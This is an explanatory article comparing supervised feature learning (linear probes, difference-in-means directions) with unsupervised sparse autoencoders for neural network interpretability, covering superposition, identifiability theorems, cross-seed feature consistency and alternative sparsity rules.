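# Supervised and unsupervised feature learning for interpretability: what each assumes and what each delivers

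## What do supervised and unsupervised feature learning mean?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. The network computes long lists of unlabeled numbers along the way, and researchers try to make sense of them by rewriting them as features, which are patterns that a person can name, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". In supervised feature learning, a researcher picks a concept, collects examples labeled as having it or not, and uses them to find the matching pattern inside the network. In unsupervised feature learning, the researcher gives an algorithm only the numbers, lets it split them into recurring components, and then tries to work out what each component stands for. The usual unsupervised tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on the internal numbers of the original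 one.

### Why single neurons are a poor guide

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the model produces at one layer or component for one input. Researchers call the individual numbers neurons where the model applies a non-linear function to each number separately. A *concept* is a property that a person can name and that an input may have.

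It would be convenient if each neuron represented one concept, and some seem to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons in the Pythia models, a family of open language models, that fire on French text and little else. It also reports a neuron in an early layer of the smallest model that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Over ten billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone who had looked only at those 20 would have taken it for a German-word neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*.

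The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five made-up features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

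Features can overlap with little error only if they are rare enough that few are present at once. Suppose five features are represented by arrows of length one, 72° apart, and feature A is read off by projecting the activation onto A's arrow. If only A is present, the reading is 1. If only one of A's neighbours is present, the reading is 0.31, and if only one of the two far arrows is present, it is −0.81. The network can remove both errors by subtracting a small threshold and setting negative results to zero. But if both neighbours are present together, the reading is 0.62 although A is absent, which is much harder to distinguish from a reading caused by A. This arrangement also produces polysemanticity, since the coordinate along A's arrow is positive for A and for both its neighbours.

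The number of directions that can be almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that an exponential number of features still fits even when each one must be recoverable with a linear function.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, two perpendicular features sit at an angle to the axes of two neurons, so both neurons respond to both features even though there are no more features than neurons. Neurons may also be a better starting point than their polysemanticity suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features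 as those from SAEs.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Both approaches usually look for directions, and so lean on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Written out, an activation a is a weighted sum:

a = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here W₁ is the direction for the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. A *feature* in this sense is a direction, or a small group of directions, that a researcher takes to stand for one concept. The hypothesis requires only that the network store features linearly. Working out that a text is French, for example, may still take many non-linear steps. Elhage and colleagues find linear storage plausible because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can detect a linearly stored feature in a single step.

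The hypothesis has a strong version (all features that networks use are directions) and a weak one (some are). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives counterexamples to the strong version, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can reply to any counterexample that they never claimed that feature was linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and set of test data. A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers trained to detect black and white discs from its activations were right 62–75% of the time, while those trained to detect "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the colours could easily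 have concluded that the network does not store the board linearly.

### Looking for French with labels

Suppose a researcher wants to find "French text" in a language model. She collects sentences in French and in other languages, runs them through the model, and records the activation at one layer, averaged over each sentence. The commonest next step is to train a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that predicts from the activation whether the concept is present:

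p = σ(w·a + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until p is close to 1 for the French sentences and close to 0 for the rest. The vector w then serves as the French feature.

The *difference-in-means direction* needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the French sentences, averages those of the others, and subtracts:

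v = mean(a, French) − mean(a, other)

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0). Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compute such vectors between pairs of languages and add them to a model's activations to switch the language it writes in, a technique called *steering*. A probe and a difference in means can give different directions from the same data, because a probe gives weight to whatever helps tell the classes apart, while a difference in means includes everything that differs on average, whether or not it helps.

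By this point, a person has chosen the concept, the labels, the layer and, most importantly, what to compare French with. If all the non-French sentences are Japanese, the direction will probably represent "Latin alphabet" as well as "French". Gurnee and colleagues point out that averaging over a sentence also makes it impossible to separate a feature for French from one for French nouns. Other supervised methods, such as concept bottleneck models, build the chosen concepts into the network itself.

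### Looking for French without labels

An SAE starts from a large pile of activations and no labels. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation a into a code z, and the decoder tries to rebuild a from that code:

z = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of z is a *latent*, and there are usually many more latents than there are numbers in a. Each latent has its own column in D, which is a direction in activation space, so the rebuilt activation â is a weighted sum of directions, just as in the linear representation hypothesis. The full set of directions is the *dictionary*. Training minimises

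loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active latent, and λ sets how much. Designers often also fix the length of each column of D. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the latents smaller and the columns longer.

Expecting latents to match nameable concepts relies on a guess about data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence contains only a few. A code with few active latents per input might therefore correspond to those concepts. For example, the loss has no term for French, but if French text is common in the training data and moves activations in a consistent direction, a latent for that direction lowers the loss.

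Researchers name the latents after training the SAE. A common procedure is to show a language model some texts on which a latent is high and some on which it is low, and ask it what the first group has in common. Deng and colleagues instead ran the same sentences in ten languages through models including Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and applied existing SAEs. For each latent and each language, they took the latent's average value on that language and subtracted its average over the other nine. A few latents per language, and often only one, scored far higher than the rest. This ranking uses language labels, so "unsupervised" describes how the dictionary was learned, but not necessarily everything researchers do with it.

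People also choose how many latents the code has, which data to train on, and which sparsity rule to apply, either the penalty above or one of several alternatives such as TopK, which keeps only the K largest latents for each input. If the training text contains hardly any French, a French latent would do little to reduce the SAE's training loss.

### Inductive bias

These choices matter because several solutions often fit the data equally well. Suppose a dictionary contains three directions of length one, pointing east, north and north-east, and the activation is (1, 1). East and north together, each at strength 1, reconstruct it exactly with a penalty of 2λ. North-east alone, at strength 1.41, does too, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Since both fit exactly, the method chooses north-east for its lower penalty. An *inductive bias* is an assumption of this kind, built into a method, that makes it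 prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Supervised methods also have inductive biases. A linear probe assumes that one direction is enough to classify a feature. Gurnee and colleagues added another assumption by limiting their probes to at most k neurons, which steers the search towards small sets of neurons even where a larger set would classify just as well.

A *structured encoding* is a code whose coordinates a researcher has constrained to a chosen form. Examples include making the code sparse and nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. Another is reserving a coordinate for each named concept, which again requires labels.

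### Four meanings of success

Whether a "French feature" produced by a probe or an SAE is good depends on its purpose. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish four outcomes, any of which can occur without the others.

*Recoverability* is whether a method finds the underlying structure when someone has specified what that structure is. The underlying structure of a real language model isn't known, so the clean tests use synthetic data. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one test in which the data came from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50.

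*Semantic interpretability* is about the description a person attaches to a feature. A good description predicts when the feature will be active, including on inputs where a rival description predicts something else. For example, a feature might be described as "French words" or as "text that is running in French". When Deng and colleagues put a Spanish beginning in front of a French noun, the French latent was less active than on the noun alone, which the description "French words" would not predict.

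*Mechanistic faithfulness* is agreement between an explanation and the computation that the unmodified model performs. A successful probe does not establish it because, as Lee and colleagues stress, later layers may not use a concept even when a linear function can read it from the activations. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Deng and colleagues removed the directions of the top two latents for a language from the activations, and the model became much worse at predicting text in that language but only slightly worse in others by comparison. The size of such an effect can be hard to interpret, however. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single French neuron in a model with 70 million parameters, its loss on French text (a measure of its prediction error) rose by 8%. The same experiment in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised the loss by 0.2%. The neuron in the larger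 model may contribute little, or other neurons may perform the same function and compensate for its absence. Switching off one neuron cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Behavioural utility* is success at a stated task. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that language latents identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. That makes them useful whether or not the model relies on them to write French. How a feature should be used also depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast studies that strengthen language features with a multilingual search system that removes them. Strengthening them makes a model answer in a chosen language, while removing them lets a French query find a matching document in another language.

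## Why can the data alone not settle which features are right?

An SAE is trained on points in activation space. The distribution of these points can reveal the directions along which the network stores its concepts, but in other cases many sets of directions fit the points equally well, however many a researcher collects.

### Two sets of axes for one cloud

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and a model uses them to store how formal a text is and how positive its mood is. Formality runs east and mood runs north, and either can be negative. Their strengths, x₁ and x₂, are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of points at (x₁, x₂) is then proportional to

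exp(−x₁²/2) · exp(−x₂²/2) = exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud is round. Now turn the axes by 45°:

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

v = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

The new coordinates are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The cloud would therefore be exactly the same if the model stored u ("formal and cheerful") and v ("casual and cheerful") instead of formality and mood. A text at (3, 1) can be described as formality 3 and mood 1 or as u = 2.83 and v = −1.41, and both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly. No method that uses only the points can determine which pair of axes is right. A sparsity penalty doesn't help, because |x₁| + |x₂| and |u| + |v| have the same average, about 1.60.

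If a typical text instead has only one of the two properties, most points lie on the east–west line or the north–south line, and the cloud is a cross whose arms are the true axes. A text at (3, 0) has one active coordinate and a penalty of 3. On the turned axes it has two active coordinates, 2.12 and −2.12, and a penalty of 4.24. The penalty for every point on the cross is 41% higher on the turned axes, so a method that minimises the penalty finds the true ones. It succeeds because the penalty is lower for sparse codes and the concepts are sparse.

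### What labels for one concept settle

Labels can also determine a direction, even in the round cloud. Suppose a researcher marks each text as formal (x₁ above 0) or informal (x₁ below 0). The formal texts have an average activation of (0.8, 0) and the informal ones (−0.8, 0), so the difference-in-means direction is (1.6, 0). If the formal texts had also been more cheerful on average, the direction would have tilted toward positive x₂.

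The labels constrain mood less. If the researcher assumes that the other concept is independent of formality, north is the only axis left. Without that assumption, she could just as well define the other concept as x₂ + ½x₁. Formality and this mixture also reconstruct every activation if formality's direction changes to (1, −½). More dimensions leave more choices. With 100 independent Gaussian concepts in 100 dimensions, labels for one concept leave the axes of the other 99 free to rotate among themselves.

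### A general impossibility theorem

The problem is not peculiar to Gaussians. Before SAEs became popular, many researchers tried to train networks without labels so that each factor behind an image, such as an object's position or colour, would get a coordinate of its own. They called this disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem starts from two or more independent factors:

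p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d)

There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although a change in any single factor changes every coordinate of f(z). Suppose one process generates images from z. A second process could start from f(z), invert f to recover z, and then generate images in the same way. Both would produce the same images with the same probabilities. A method that uses only the images can't distinguish the two processes, and if it separates the factors in z, it mixes up those in f(z).

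With Gaussian factors, f can be the 45° turn. With other distributions, f can stretch each coordinate until it is Gaussian, turn the axes, and undo the stretching. The proof needs the factors to be independent, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors.

The stretching matters because it makes f non-linear. Suppose formality and mood are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the network stores them linearly. The cloud is now a square with sides parallel to the true axes. A researcher who accepts the linear representation hypothesis can reject the rival factors, because they can produce the same square only through a non-linear map. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out methods with suitable inductive biases. Locatello and colleagues say that the method needs a bias that singles out some solutions, and the data need a structure that makes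 those solutions the true ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds two alternatives, which are explicit labels and implicit supervision, such as knowing that two images are neighbouring frames of a video.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds each (a seed fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights). The seed and settings such as the strength of the penalty affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. These methods favoured independent coordinates over sparse ones, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about SAEs.

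### Concept extraction as a search for a generative model

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, bring SAEs into the same framework. They treat concept extraction as a search for a generative model, which consists of a distribution over concepts and a rule, possibly random, that turns concepts into activations. A researcher with a model that would produce the observed activations can run it backwards to get from an activation to its concepts. A family of such models is *identifiable* if any two members that produce the same distribution of activations also agree on the concepts, up to trivial changes such as relabelling.

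Their simplest example of failure has only two possible activations, u and v, each occurring half the time. In one model, concept A occurs three-quarters of the time and concept B the rest. A produces u two-thirds of the time and v one-third, while B always produces v. So u occurs ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of the time, as required. In a second model, concepts C and D each occur half the time, C always produces u, and D always produces v. The two models fit the data equally well, but v is equally likely to come from A or B in the first and always comes from D in the second. The models differ in how much of the variation comes from the concepts and how much from noise in the way the network represents them.

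Squires and Ravikumar's main result, the *intersection theorem*, turns identifiability into a question about redefinitions of the concepts, such as replacing x₁ and x₂ with u and v. If a redefinition is consistent with the researcher's assumptions about both the concepts (for instance, that they are independent) and the map from concepts to activations (for instance, that it is linear), it gives a rival model that no amount of data can rule out. If only trivial redefinitions are consistent with both, the concepts are identifiable. The theorem applies when every model in the family first maps concepts one-to-one and continuously and then adds the same kind of noise, so it does not cover the A/B example.

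If we assume only that the map is linear, any invertible linear redefinition of the concepts fits the data equally well. If we also assume that the concepts are independent and have equal variance, only rotations and reflections remain, which is the problem with the round cloud. Assuming that at most one concept is Gaussian removes the rotations too. Comon proved this in 1994, and it is the basis of independent component analysis.

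### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Independent component analysis usually assumes no more concepts than dimensions, whereas SAEs are used to find many more. Sparsity can still make the dictionary unique. Let s be the largest number of concepts active at once, and let the *spark* of a dictionary be the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels to zero. Squires and Ravikumar use their theorem to recover the classical result that if the spark is greater than 2s and the data cover all combinations of s concepts, only one dictionary fits, up to the order and scale of its directions.

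The factor of 2 comes from comparing two codes. If two different codes with at most s active latents each gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s directions that cancels to zero. The earlier dictionary of east, north and north-east has a spark of 3, since no two of these directions are parallel but all three together can cancel. If only one latent can be active, every activation has a single code, because 3 is greater than 2. If two can be active, guaranteeing a single code requires a spark above 4, which this dictionary lacks, and the activation (1, 1) does have two codes.

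Finding the feature directions requires data that combine concepts in different ways. Suppose inputs about dogs in French fill one plane in activation space, and inputs about dogs in legal language fill another. The planes meet in a line, and that line is the dog direction. If dogs appeared only in French texts and French texts were only about dogs, there would be no second plane. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) points out that no method can separate two features that always occur together.

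They also prove a uniqueness result that covers dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose the true dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly from at most K features, its directions are distinct enough, and the data are rich enough in every combination of K features. Then any smaller dictionary that also rebuilds every activation exactly must use at least 2K features on some inputs. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves him a word when he describes the two together, but describing a tree on its own now takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

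These theorems assume perfect reconstruction, which trained SAEs don't achieve. With some error, the directions must be clearly distinct, so researchers ask for low *coherence* (the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions) or for the stronger *restricted isometry property*. The latter requires that, for every code z with few active latents,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

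where D is the dictionary and δ is small. Any small group of directions is then almost perpendicular, and clearly different codes produce clearly different activations. But a dictionary of 4,096 directions with 40 active at a time has about 10⁹⁶ combinations to check. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, check only combinations that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet this weaker condition, reconstruct well, and use sufficiently varied combinations and strengths of latents. The remaining difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. When they later formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their assumption about varied strengths was too weak and had to replace it.

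### Why ordinary sparse autoencoders may fall short

The standard SAE loss has no term for spark or coherence, so the usual family of SAE models lacks the uniqueness guarantee, as Squires and Ravikumar note. Nelson and colleagues add that ReLU and TopK SAEs generally allow only positive latents, so a property with two poles, such as formality, needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. Such a pair has the highest possible coherence, because coherence is measured by the absolute value of cosine similarity.

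The encoder, one linear map followed by a sparsity rule, may also be too simple to find the best code even when the dictionary is right. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs* on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions and 3,072 true directions. The dictionary of a TopK SAE was almost correct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true one, but the SAE's latents had an average correlation of only 0.86 with the true strengths. When the researchers kept the dictionary and solved for the best code separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.95. With 12,288 true directions, the dictionary was wrong (a similarity of 0.18), and better codes made no difference.

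Even a dictionary that every training run agreed on might not determine a unique code for each activation. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary that contains two pairs of directions in the same plane. For example, let one pair be east and north, and let the other be the unit vectors pointing towards (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (3, 3) is 3 of east plus 3 of north, and it is also about 2.24 of each direction in the second pair. Both codes have two active latents and zero error, so the objective of a TopK SAE with K = 2 scores them equally, and two runs could activate entirely different latents on the same text. The usual sparsity penalty would break this particular tie, because the coefficients sum to 6 in the first code and about 4.47 in the second. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, so how often SAEs learn them is an empirical question.

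### How many latents recur across training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained the same SAE twice with different seeds, using identical data in an identical order. Each latent has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder direction. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder and once by decoder, to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

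By this standard, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell as the researchers added latents or allowed more to be active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

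Training runs can disagree even if one dictionary is better than all the others, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the best dictionary is ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local minima, where different runs can stop. Better training could fix that, but resolving a real tie, like the one in the round cloud, requires a further assumption or labels.

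The share that recurs also depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds with K = 64, about 56% with K = 128, and almost none with K = 256. The share also depends on how researchers count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses both a strict standard like Paulo and Belrose's and a looser one, under which a latent needs only some counterpart with a similarity above 0.7.

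Some of the disagreement may be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the unstable features of different runs span much the same subspaces, even though the individual directions differ. Similarly, people can agree on the plane of the round cloud and still choose different axes within it. The paper also reports that the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

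Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found more agreement between SAEs. They trained SAEs of increasing size on two models that turn each text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, again with a similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE up to 131,072 latents. They attribute this to small SAEs finding the most common features and larger ones adding rarer features. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's lower figures, which cover every latent in a large SAE, including the rare ones. A direction is also more likely to have a match among 131,072 others than among 4,096.

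### Training for consistency

Nelson and colleagues tried to meet the conditions of their theorem with three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative latents, penalised dictionaries whose directions were too similar within the combinations the encoder favours, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The table compares independent runs on synthetic data and on activations from Pythia-160M. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity after matching. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, so 1 means complete agreement.

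| SAE (each row adds one change) | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Code overlap, synthetic | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative latents | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Dictionary penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data, the full method is almost perfectly consistent. On Pythia, it is slightly less consistent than the plain TopK SAE, although it has the lowest reconstruction error of the four. Allowing negative latents was the only change that raised either score on Pythia. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, the same change raised code overlap by less than 0.01. The dictionary penalty then raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59, and the five-step encoder cut it to 0.36. Nelson and colleagues suspect the remaining obstacle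 is optimisation, but they also say their SAEs may be too small to represent the activations adequately.

Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, has no encoder. It finds each input's code by solving an optimisation problem, updates the dictionary using those codes, and repeats. It also penalises directions that are active together and nearly parallel. In 16 synthetic settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed, it recovered the true dictionary and codes almost perfectly. On activations from two language models and two vision models, runs with different seeds had an average dictionary similarity of 0.84 and a correlation between matched latents of 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best of the six on each measure. ConSDL takes more compute to train, and the researchers tested it only on small models.

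Consistency scores can also mislead. When Choi and colleagues left out the penalty on similar directions, dictionary similarity on Pythia rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but 3,191 of the 12,288 directions were duplicates. In their synthetic tests, methods whose dictionaries agreed more across seeds also tended to recover more of the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. They use this correlation to justify consistency as a stand-in for recovery when the true dictionary is unknown, but warn that consistency alone doesn't establish recovery.

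The warning matters because every run has the same inductive biases, so every run can make the same mistake. If two concepts always occurred together in the training data, every run might return a single direction for the pair. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, normally gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, whether or not they mean anything. Changing the data is a harder test than repeating the run. When Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a match, compared with a median of 1% for principal components. The shared SAE directions are therefore less likely to be accidents of one dataset, but the SAEs still had the same sparsity rule and underlying model.

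A feature's failure to recur also doesn't show that it is meaningless. Two incomplete dictionaries can each contain real features that the other lacks. Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs can't both be correct if they find different candidate mechanisms, but that argument applies to dictionaries that claim to be complete. For example, Paulo and Belrose found a latent in one Pythia SAE that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting which texts would activate the latent. Its closest available partner in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10.

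## What does a sparse autoencoder assume about concepts?

Every SAE has a rule that limits which latents can be active. The rule is in effect an assumption about how concepts occur in activations, for instance that every input contains about the same number of concepts. If the assumption is wrong, the SAE can still reconstruct activations well, but with latents that don't match the concepts.

### Four sparsity rules

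The encoder's linear map first gives each latent a *pre-activation*, v = Ea + b. The sparsity rule then turns the vector v into the code z.

The *L1 penalty* is the term λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) in the standard SAE loss, used with a ReLU encoder. It grows in proportion to a concept's strength, which suits concepts that are usually absent and rarely strong. The penalty also makes latents too small. Suppose a latent's direction has length one and its correct value is 3. Training minimises (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the latent's value is 2.5. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this shrinkage occurs even when exactly the right latents are active. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a closed-form solution for SAE training and found that standard SAEs generally shrink features, or lose them altogether, unless the true features are extremely sparse.

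*TopK* has no penalty to shrink the latents, only a limit on their number:

zᵢ = vᵢ if vᵢ is among the K largest, otherwise 0

A sparse autoencoder assumes that every input needs about the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or the last word of a complicated legal argument.

*BatchTopK* relaxes this by fixing only the average number of active latents per input. It keeps the B × K largest pre-activations across a batch of B inputs. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch. Lamsiyah and colleagues summarise experiments on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B in which BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK did. Results against JumpReLU were mixed when measured by how much using the reconstructions worsened the language model's predictions.

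*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ, which it learns in training:

zᵢ = vᵢ if vᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

The penalty is usually on the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations. This number changes in jumps, so training has to use approximate gradients. JumpReLU assumes that each concept has a minimum strength, and that a weaker response is probably interference from other concepts.

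The table applies the four rules to the same made-up pre-activations for two texts and four latents.

| Rule | Text A | Text B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-activations | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0.6, 0.4, −1 |
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, K = 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1, 1, 3.5, 0.3 | 5, 4, 0, 0.5 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

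TopK can discard a response of 3 in one text but keep a response of 0.6 in another. BatchTopK avoids this, but it treats a response of 3 as equally important in every latent. JumpReLU can treat 3 as noise in one latent and 0.5 as a real signal in another.

Another approach is to predict how many latents an input needs. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du) uses linear probes to show that activations linearly encode a text's complexity, and sets the number of active latents based on that complexity. Across ten language models, its SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs with fixed sparsity. The method assumes that more complex texts contain more concepts.

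### The shape of a concept

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe these rules geometrically. An encoder has a set S of permitted codes, and it outputs the permitted code nearest to the pre-activations:

z = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative coordinates, so (3, −1, 2) becomes (3, 0, 2). For TopK, vectors in S must also have at most K non-zero coordinates, so with K = 1 the same vector becomes (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines ReLU with a second projection, onto vectors of zeros and ones, which determines which latents are on.

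The set S restricts each latent's *receptive field*, the region of activation space where the latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A latent can therefore be active on exactly the inputs with a concept only if a flat boundary separates their activations from those of all other inputs.

Under TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents, so the regions where it is active can have more varied shapes. But if we ignore the biases, doubling an activation doubles every pre-activation, so the same K latents stay active. TopK can therefore separate concepts by angle but not by distance from the origin. A fixed K also suits concepts that all vary in the same number of dimensions. If activations vary in 3 dimensions for one concept and 30 for another, K = 3 is too small for the second, while K = 30 allows 27 more latents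 than are needed for the first.

Some real concepts break these assumptions. Truth may need only one dimension, but the days of the week form a circle, which takes up two. Hindupur and colleagues also cite "onion" features, which depend on an activation's magnitude, so a network can store different things at different distances along one direction.

To handle both problems, they designed an SAE called SpaDE. It gives each latent a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and computes

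z = sparsemax(−λ‖a − wᵢ‖²)

where the sparsemax function finds the nearest vector whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to 1. It turns (1, 0.8, −1) into (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (3, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), so the number of active latents can vary. Latents respond to activations near their prototypes, and the corresponding assumption is that distance separates the concepts.

Hindupur and colleagues compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs in four settings. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when a latent is active on exactly the inputs that contain a concept.

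The simplest dataset had clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. A straight line could isolate each cluster far from the origin, but not those close to it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on the separable clusters but never above 0.5 on the others. TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

Another dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other three SAEs reached 80% for nearly every cluster and setting, because they could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

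The third test used activations from small transformers the researchers had trained on an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. TopK again needed a different K for each part of speech. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On DINOv2 activations for ten classes of images, SpaDE had the best single-class latents for every class, and some, including those for French horns and petrol pumps, had perfect scores.

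These tests are stronger evidence that common SAEs miss certain structures than that SpaDE is the right replacement. Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE for the two properties they tested, and compact clusters suit an encoder based on distance. They also chose mutually exclusive concepts, whereas people usually argue for SAEs on the grounds that one activation combines several concepts. SpaDE can also make latents too specialised, and in the two-dimensional test it split one concept in two.

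### Too many active latents

The number of latents allowed to be active (K) can matter as much as the shape of their receptive fields. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) reports a synthetic test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% at K = 20 to 24.2% at K = 30 and 23.4% at K = 50. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the data were 42-dimensional activations built from 128 known features, with half the samples being sums of 3 features and half sums of 20. The SAE had 8,192 latents, and a feature counted as recovered if its alignment with a learned direction reached 0.9.

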